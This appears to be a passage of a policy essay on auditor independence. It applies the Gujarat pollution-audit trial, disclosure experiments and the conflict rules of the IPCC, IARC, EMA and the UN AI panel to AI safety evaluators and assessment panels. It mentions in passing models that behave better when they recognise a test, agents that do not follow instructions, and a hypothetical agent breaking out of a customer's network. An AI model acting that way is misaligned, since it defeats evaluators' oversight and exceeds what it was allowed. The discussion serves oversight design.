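Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors.

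| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors hired by the plants reported only 7% of particle readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and didn't just replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

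Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports this as a 28% reduction in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than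 1.5 times the limit.

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the bonus was not randomly assigned. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without surprise checks, for example, a plant could bribe even an auditor it had not chosen.

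Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, but by 2019 it had not introduced the on-site re-checks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped pay for the study. The experiment doesn't show how well random assignment and fixed fees work without the re-checks.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed an expensive trial to learn that auditors are more honest when the audited firm doesn't pay them, and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The direction of the result is unsurprising, but its size is more informative, because 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant under the old system even though it had certification, limits on repeat business and, on paper, severe penalties.

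### Telling the audience about a conflict

Disclosure is a more common remedy than reassigning auditors, partly because nobody has to give up a client. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes their experiment, in which 147 students played either advisors or estimators. The estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds, then guessed how much money was in it, and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisors had examined the jar closely and sent the estimators a suggested value.

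Some advisors earned more when the estimators guessed accurately, and their suggestions were within a dollar of what they privately believed. Others earned more when the estimators guessed high. These advisors inflated their suggestions by an average of $3.32 when the estimators didn't know about the incentive, and by more than $7 when a note disclosed it.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure can make advice more biased. Advisors who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. The jars held $18.16 on average, and disclosure raised the average suggestion from advisors with a conflict from $20.16 to $24.16. Estimators would have had to subtract an extra $4 from the advice to do as well as they would have without the warning,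 and the researchers found that people generally discount biased advice too little.

The dissertation also describes a test of whether warnings help people ignore a misleading number. The researchers asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions still pulled these students' answers up or down, and the warnings made no significant difference.

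Students guessing the value of coins have no professional reputation to protect, so these results may not apply to working auditors. Later research is mixed. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both proposed mechanisms and again found that disclosure could backfire. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results conflict, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can limit the harm. They reply that disclosure does best in experiments that make the advisor's lying unrealistically obvious. Bias is harder to spot in medicine and similar settings.

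In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisors who had a reputation to maintain. They concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make the problem worse, but might be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients. Competition did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, probably because their clients were the factories they audited. Unlike a client who relies on the advice, a factory under inspection may prefer leniency to accuracy.

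Readers can also discount industry-funded research too much. In a 2012 study led by Aaron Kesselheim, 269 American internists read short descriptions of drug trials, in which the researchers randomly varied each trial's quality and stated funder. MDedge's *Just say no* reports that the doctors were 32% less likely to say they would prescribe a drug when the description named a company as the funder than when it named no funder. They were 36% less likely to say so when the trial's design was poor than when it was average. Both figures appear to be reductions in odds, so the change in probability was smaller. Petrie-Flom Center (2012) notes that the doctors marked down even large, well-designed trials if industry had paid for them. Kesselheim's team thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding.

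The doctors had some justification, because Cochrane's review found that company-sponsored trials reach favourable results more often even when their methods look sound. But a uniform discount also penalises a company that pays for a rigorous study. The coin-jar and physician experiments are compatible, because readers learn from a disclosure that bias is possible but not how large it is, so they have to guess and may correct for too little or too much of it.

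### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

AI developers generally choose their outside evaluators, usually pay any fee, and control access to unreleased models. This arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat, although there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results. It is more independent than the one at Boeing, where the company's own employees did some of the checking.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei offered independent evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research unprecedented access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, reports that evaluators broadly welcomed the offers. They wanted to examine intermediate versions of a model as well as the finished one to find out when worrying behaviour first appeared, which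 would help with models that recognise when they are being tested. But neither company would say which evaluators it would admit, when, what they would see or what they could publish.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners responded with a list of conditions, and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton backed it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have full editorial control, that no developer own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on their findings. It also asks developers to admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree. These conditions would rule out the cruder kinds of influence, but would not by themselves stop a developer from replacing a critical evaluator with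 a more lenient one the following year. This kind of shopping around was part of the problem in Gujarat.

The same month, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an agreement with President Trump that covers audits, internal controls and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Each company hires its own auditors, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

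Existing laws mostly leave these choices to developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used third-party evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. It therefore relies on disclosure, the remedy with weaker experimental support. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but does not require outside testers. At the US federal level, vetting is voluntary and the government's testing centre has a budget of only $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch*, in which the think tank Third Way argues for compulsory vetting.

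A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the government would license "independent verification organizations" and each very large developer would have to retain one to judge whether its precautions against catastrophe were adequate. A separate auditor would certify that the developer was following its own safety framework, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was still in committee in September.

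Licensing verifiers would be better than no oversight, but Gujarat's auditors were also licensed and had to renew their licences every two years. Under the bill, each developer would still pick its verifier from the approved list. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, welcomes the "competitive marketplace" of verifiers it would create. The Gujarat results suggest that if verifiers compete for developers' business, some will do so by being lenient unless someone checks their work.

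### Assigning evaluators from a common fund

A closer copy of the Gujarat reform would assign evaluators at random, pay them a fixed fee from a common fund financed by developers, and have a second team repeat a random share of the tests. An industry body could run this system. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test models before release, following a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) compares his plan to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. But if the developers controlled the body, they would still be choosing their own evaluators, as a group rather than individually.

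Someone would also have to decide which evaluators are qualified. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have funded and staffed much of the work on AI risk. Choosing evaluators by lottery would make it harder for either side to pick a friendly one, but it would also give both sides a reason to fight over who is eligible.

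Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and more wanted to join the trial than it could use. Few organisations can evaluate an advanced AI model, and if only three are eligible, a developer can keep on good terms with all of them. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex businesses, but these would give the evaluator and developer more time to grow close. On the other hand, they expect reputation to restrain auditors better in a market with a few prominent firms, though they cite American financial auditing and credit rating as evidence that reputation is not enough without oversight.

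Secrecy is another obstacle to repeating AI safety tests. The engineering colleges could repeat a pollution reading without learning much of commercial value, but a team that repeats a safety test on an unreleased model may need access that the developer considers a security risk. Each additional team increases that risk.

The re-check would be the hardest part to copy for AI. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and compared the readings with a legal limit, but AI has no equivalent of a smokestack reading. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a federal plan proposed by OpenAI relies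 on evaluation and audit methods that don't exist yet. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Repeating an AI test can still show whether an evaluator reported it honestly. Suppose an evaluator reports no failures in 300 attempts, and a second team running the same test on the same model finds five in 300. If both teams tested and reported in the same way, all five failures would fall in the second run only about 3% of the time. One such result could be bad luck, but several from the same evaluator would be hard to explain innocently. Repeating the test would not show whether it measures anything dangerous. An accuracy bonus is riskier for the same reason. Without a true value to compare against, the fund could only reward agreement with the second team, which would discourage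 evaluators from trying better tests.

Honest reports also need consequences. Gujarat's heaviest polluters cut their pollution when they faced closure or the loss of electricity, while plants slightly over the limit had little reason to change and mostly didn't. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The voluntary agreement with the White House has no comparable penalty, so a developer could decide for itself how to respond to an unfavourable audit under it.

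## How assessment bodies guard against funders and industry

An auditor examines one developer's model. A declaration that a whole class of AI systems is safe would more likely come from an assessment body, a panel that reviews existing research and states what is known and how certain it is. Most such panels run no tests themselves, so they rely on rules about who serves, what members disclose and who approves the wording to guard against interested parties.

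### Climate, cancer, medicines, tobacco and AI

The IPCC and IARC, the cancer agency that classified glyphosate in 2015, are assessment bodies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises the EU on which drugs to license. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments, rather than a panel, to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry. The newest body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026.

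| | IPCC | IARC | EMA | Article 5.3 | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes experts | Governments and observer organisations | Anyone, after a public call | Mostly national drug regulators | Each government picks its own officials | Anyone, after an open call |
| May company staff serve? | Yes, as authors | Only as observers, without a vote | No | No, under the treaty's guidelines | Yes, up to two per employer |
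| What they disclose, and to whom | Their interests, to the IPCC in confidence | Their interests, to IARC, which publishes the relevant ones | Their interests, to the public | Governments disclose their contacts with the industry | Their interests, to the UN |
| Who rules on conflicts | IPCC leaders, with UN lawyers | IARC staff | EMA staff | Each government | The UN, at nomination |
| Who pays | Governments | Governments and research grants | Mostly drug companies, through fees | Governments | Three governments and a private fund |
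| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The expert group | The expert committee | Governments | The panel |

None of these bodies has closed every route by which funders and industry could influence it. The EMA keeps drug-company employees off its committees but gets most of its money from fees those companies pay. The IPCC accepts oil-company employees as authors but gets its money from governments. IARC lets an "invited specialist" with a conflict of interest answer the group's questions, but not draft the evaluation or vote on it. This rule covers more than industry ties. The one invited specialist at the glyphosate meeting had part-time work with an environmental group.

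Article 5.3 is the strictest of these rules because the treaty's members regard the tobacco industry's interests as irreconcilable with public health. Few people take that view of AI companies, which sell many useful products.

### The IPCC's rules since 2010

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its first 23 years. It adopted one after readers found a serious error in its 2007 assessment, which said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Critics also questioned the chairman's advisory work for companies, though an audit found that he had not profited from it. In March 2010 the chairman and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August the reviewers reported that the process had worked well overall, but they recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy for leaders,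 authors and staff, stricter handling of sources not published in journals, and more consistent statements of uncertainty.

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, which governments adopted in May 2011, covers any current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion doesn't count unless its holder stands to gain from it, and the IPCC deals with strong opinions by balancing its author teams. Scientists who have publicly called for a carbon tax or who think climate models exaggerate warming can therefore serve. A similar distinction might have helped the National Academies in 2024, when opponents of their panel treated public statements and financial ties as much the same thing.

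Candidates fill in a disclosure form before the IPCC appoints them. The scientists who lead each working group review the authors' forms, and a committee that includes lawyers from the IPCC's two parent UN organisations reviews the leaders' forms. All the forms stay confidential. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts each expert's form in a searchable database. Confidentiality probably encourages fuller answers and gives opposition researchers less material, but readers have to trust the IPCC's leaders to judge their colleagues fairly.

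The policy did not keep oil-company staff out. Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil and Mustafa Babiker of Saudi Aramco were both lead authors of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. That report still concluded that holding warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050, a finding oil companies were unlikely to want. Two people on a team of about 90 can't set its main conclusions. They could have more influence over a paragraph on a subject few of their colleagues know well, such as carbon capture, and the report's main conclusion doesn't show whether they did.

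Review is the IPCC's main check on its reports. Experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a second, and the IPCC publishes every comment with the authors' reply. The 2021 assessment of physical science received 78,007 comments, more than 300 for each author. The IPCC now also lists the changes that authors make to chapters to match the approved summary. Benjamin Santer's edits of December 1995 would have been much harder to misrepresent if such a list had existed.

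Governments then approve the summary line by line, by consensus. They can't make it contradict the chapters, but they can cut material from it. In 2014 Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had removed most of the material on his topic. That material stayed in the chapter, which far fewer people read than the summary.

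Critics of the IPCC often point out that requiring consensus among governments weakens warnings. It would also weaken reassurance, because one unconvinced country could hold up a sentence declaring something safe. But reaching consensus takes time, and an AI model is usually obsolete long before an assessment cycle as long as the IPCC's would end. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, puts that cycle at six to seven years and writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

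### Should company experts sit on the panel?

Company staff know things about AI models that outsiders don't, including results from unreleased versions and how safeguards fail. They can also catch misreadings of their own data before publication. A panel without them might rely on whatever developers choose to publish, so the companies would still have plenty of influence, but the panel would have no company staff to question.

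However, an employee who votes to call an employer's product unsafe may face consequences at work, and one who holds shares has a direct financial stake in the vote. Confidentiality agreements can also stop company experts from sharing the knowledge they were invited to provide. The coin-jar experiments suggest that disclosing these ties to readers is a weak remedy.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) offered a compromise before the UN settled on the panel's design. A core committee of 15 to 20 experts, none with current ties to industry or government, would write the main report. Each of four working groups could include up to three people with industry ties. Companies would also have an advisory council that met the committee at least three times a year and could add footnotes to the report by unanimous agreement. Morse and colleagues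 expected companies to share more information if asked for it regularly.

Their plan draws on companies' knowledge without giving them a vote on the main text, much as IARC does. However, its definition of a tie covers current jobs and substantial consulting pay but doesn't mention shares, and it explicitly admits former employees. Someone who left a developer last month with $2 million in stock might therefore qualify for the core committee.

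Morse and colleagues also proposed a council of 40 governments that could amend the report by a two-thirds vote, or add dissenting footnotes. That would be quicker than the IPCC's consensus process. It would take 27 governments to change a sentence and 14 to block a change, so no single country could hold up a warning or a reassurance.

### The UN panel's members and money

The UN's final design is a single panel, with no council of governments and no separate tier for industry. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's membership at 40 people, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and must keep doing so if appointed. The resolution doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures or include a procedure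 for recusal. No more than two members may share an employer, but the resolution doesn't limit the total number of company employees, so 20 companies could in principle fill every seat.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's artificial intelligence panel. Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* reports that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained over a possible conflict of interest involving the Russian member, a managing director at the state-owned Sberbank. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish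 those procedures.

Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counts four panel members with primary posts at large US technology firms. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The count of four somewhat understates the industry presence, since another member is a co-founder and the chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing. Still, most members are academics, and four votes out of 40 could decide a vote only if the other members were closely divided.

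The panel also had to write its own working rules. The IPCC's member governments decide its conflict-of-interest policy and how it approves reports, but Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on such details for the AI panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. That left the rules to the panel's co-chairs (the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa) and up to three vice-chairs.

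The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared about three months after the panel's first working session in March. By then, the members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up.

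The panel did not issue an early declaration of safety, whether or not its funders or company members wanted one. It wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions, that some already don't, and that independent bodies able to assess such risks "remain embryonic".

### What the critics found missing

Tucker and colleagues, of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, published their criticism a week after the report. They say they have no evidence of capture, but they object that readers can't check for it. The UN named the donors but didn't disclose how much each gave or on what conditions, and it published no declarations of interest for individual members.

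They also object to how the panel treated evidence. The report warns that developers do many safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on material from developers or organisations close to them. For example, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, the report's box on dangerous cyber abilities supports its claims about an Anthropic model with two Anthropic web pages and a post by a participant in Anthropic's security programme. Such sources may be accurate, and for a new model there may be few others. But conflict-of-interest rules can't fix this reliance on them, because a panel with no company employees would have the same problem.

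The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. Its report says that the members broadly agree and that none of them "is expected to endorse every single point", but not who disagreed about what. Tucker and colleagues think this obscures the disagreement that policymakers need to see. I agree, because if the panel's view on safety ever shifts, readers will want to know whether three members or eighteen had doubts.

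They worried about interference from governments and thought it unclear whether states could filter the panel's work. The UN's FAQ on the panel and the report partly address this concern. The FAQ says the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the report says the members had full discretion over its content. The secretariat's independence is less clear. Oweke reports that governments didn't want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for influence over AI. That office now coordinates it, although the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance.

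Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report gives so much space to catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's most prominent members research. They object that the report is too alarming, but the panel would also need to explain its choice of topics if the report were too reassuring.

They propose five changes:

- publish the method for weighing evidence and reaching conclusions
- publish records of the panel's deliberations and its replies to expert comments
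- set out competing views, with stated levels of confidence
- publish each member's interests and the donors' terms, and create a standing committee with rules for recusal
- pool the donations, and separate the scientific work from the UN's digital office

Dignum has a tie of her own, which the article discloses: she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

### The Byline Times report and the UN's response

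Ahmed (2026) reported on 25 September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. The UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest, according to the headline.

At least one of the panel's four named donors, the Omidyar Network, has reportedly invested in an AI developer. Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, quotes a notice in The Guardian that the network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. If it still owns them, it would gain from Anthropic's success, but it's less obvious what it would want the panel to write. A finding that AI is safe could help Anthropic sell its models, while a frightening one could lead to rules that Anthropic is better prepared for than its rivals. The Omidyar Network has also funded Tech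 Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, so its funding evidently doesn't prevent criticism of projects it supports.

Some evidence suggests that the panel has safeguards beyond those in its founding resolution. In a November newsletter article, *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) says that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. Kahl presents this as good practice. It is better than disclosure alone, but outsiders would need to see the declarations to judge whether the right people stepped aside.

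### The International AI Safety Report

After hosting a summit in November 2023, Britain commissioned a separate assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which gave more authority to its chair, Bengio. Kahl writes that Bengio controlled the report's scope and who wrote it. Nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advise him but don't approve the text line by line. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) describes procedures for handling disagreement. The writers should explain where experts disagree and why, and if they can't reach agreement, the report can record the dissenting views. On paper, this deals with disagreement better than the UN panel's general disclaimer.

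The report's conflict rules are harder to assess. In April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, to supply staff for the report. Officials prepared the legally required conflict assessment but did not publish it. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a British programme that funds alignment research. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, though the government says the board has no role in choosing grants. Kahl is concerned that each institution checks its own decision and nobody has to show how the roles interact. He makes no allegation against Bengio.

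A safety laboratory has more to gain from governments that remain worried, so these ties don't point towards reassurance. But Bengio leads both of the main international assessments, and India's adviser to the Safety Report, Balaraman Ravindran, is also a member of the UN panel. If the two bodies one day agreed that some kind of AI was safe, that should not count as two independent opinions.

### A worked example: declaring AI agents safe

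Suppose governments ask a 20-member panel whether AI agents that manage company computer networks are safe enough to sell without further restrictions. Four members work for developers that want the answer to be yes.

The panel would first have to replace "safe" with a claim that a test could contradict. It might choose the claim that agents using the listed models, with safeguards on, take a seriously harmful unauthorised action in fewer than one task in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent tasks with no such action.

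Suppose developers have registered 40 test runs of 1,000 tasks each. They publish only 30, none with a failure, and these just meet the standard. If a rule counted each unreported registered run as containing one failure, the total would be ten failures in 40,000 tasks, or one in 4,000, and the claim would fail. Developers could avoid this penalty by publishing every run.

The rule slows the assessment, because the developer would have to repeat runs that went missing for innocent reasons, such as a software crash. The panel would also want records from a limited release, since models may behave better when they recognise a test. Some customers would then have to use the agents before anyone had declared them safe, and the panel would have to wait months for the data. Some of the best records will be too sensitive to publish. The panel would lose information by refusing them, but to use them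 it would need outsiders to inspect them on the developer's premises.

**Votes and dissent.** Assume that the four company members would vote yes whatever the evidence. With weak evidence, each of the other 16 has a 40% chance of finding it convincing, and with strong evidence an 80% chance. If they decide independently, the voting rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | Yes votes needed from the 16 | Chance of a declaration on weak evidence | Chance on strong evidence |
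|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, all 20 vote | 7 | 47% | Over 99% |
| Three-quarters majority, all 20 vote | 11 | 2% | 92% |
| Three-quarters majority, company members recused | 12 | 0.5% | 80% |

If all 20 members had the same 40% chance of being convinced, a simple majority would approve the weak case only 13% of the time. Four committed votes raise that to 47%. The strictest rule almost eliminates the risk of approving the weak case, but it also rejects one sound case in five, and those developers must come back with more evidence. Real members talk to one another and read the same papers, so they are more likely to be wrong together than in this calculation.

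Developers could also look for a friendlier panel. If panels decided by simple majority, a developer that went to three separate panels with the same make-up would have an 85% chance of getting the weak case approved by at least one. To prevent this, governments would have to name the panel in advance and allow a second vote only on new evidence.

With a high threshold, five firm opponents among the 16 could block a declaration forever. Recusal wouldn't remove them, because rules like the IPCC's don't count an opinion as a conflict of interest. The panel could ask every dissenter to publish their reasons and say what result would change their mind. Anyone who couldn't name such a result would lose some credibility but keep their vote. However, a party that dislikes the declaration could quote the published dissent for years, as the Global Climate Coalition quoted Lindzen and Michaels.

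Someone outside the panel should decide who may vote, using criteria set before the candidates are known. Anyone who works for an AI developer, owns shares in one, or has a paid role in a lawsuit against one would be barred from drafting and voting, but could still present evidence and answer questions in recorded sessions. Objections to a member would have to arrive before work begins, unless they concern a tie that the member hid. This deadline would keep critics from removing members one at a time once they see where the panel is heading.

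Criteria much stricter than that would leave too few experts to choose from. Judging by Abdalla and Abdalla's count of computer science professors, excluding everyone who had ever taken money from a large technology company would roughly halve the pool, and those left might know less about the newest systems. Publishing old grants and excluding only people with current stakes would be more practical, though some risk from industrial selection would remain.

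A declaration should expire, perhaps after a year, and should never extend automatically to a new model. Suspending a declaration should be easier than making one. Five members could be enough to reopen the question, and any of a short list of events, such as an agent breaking out of a customer's network, could suspend the declaration the same day while the panel investigates. The FAA, by contrast, let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first fatal crash.

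Making suspension easy hurts honest developers and their customers. A hospital that depends on an agent might have to switch it off over an incident that turned out to be a typing error. Rivals could also report incidents to get a competitor suspended. The panel would need technical staff on call to separate real failures from false alarms within days, and the developers employ the people best able to do this.
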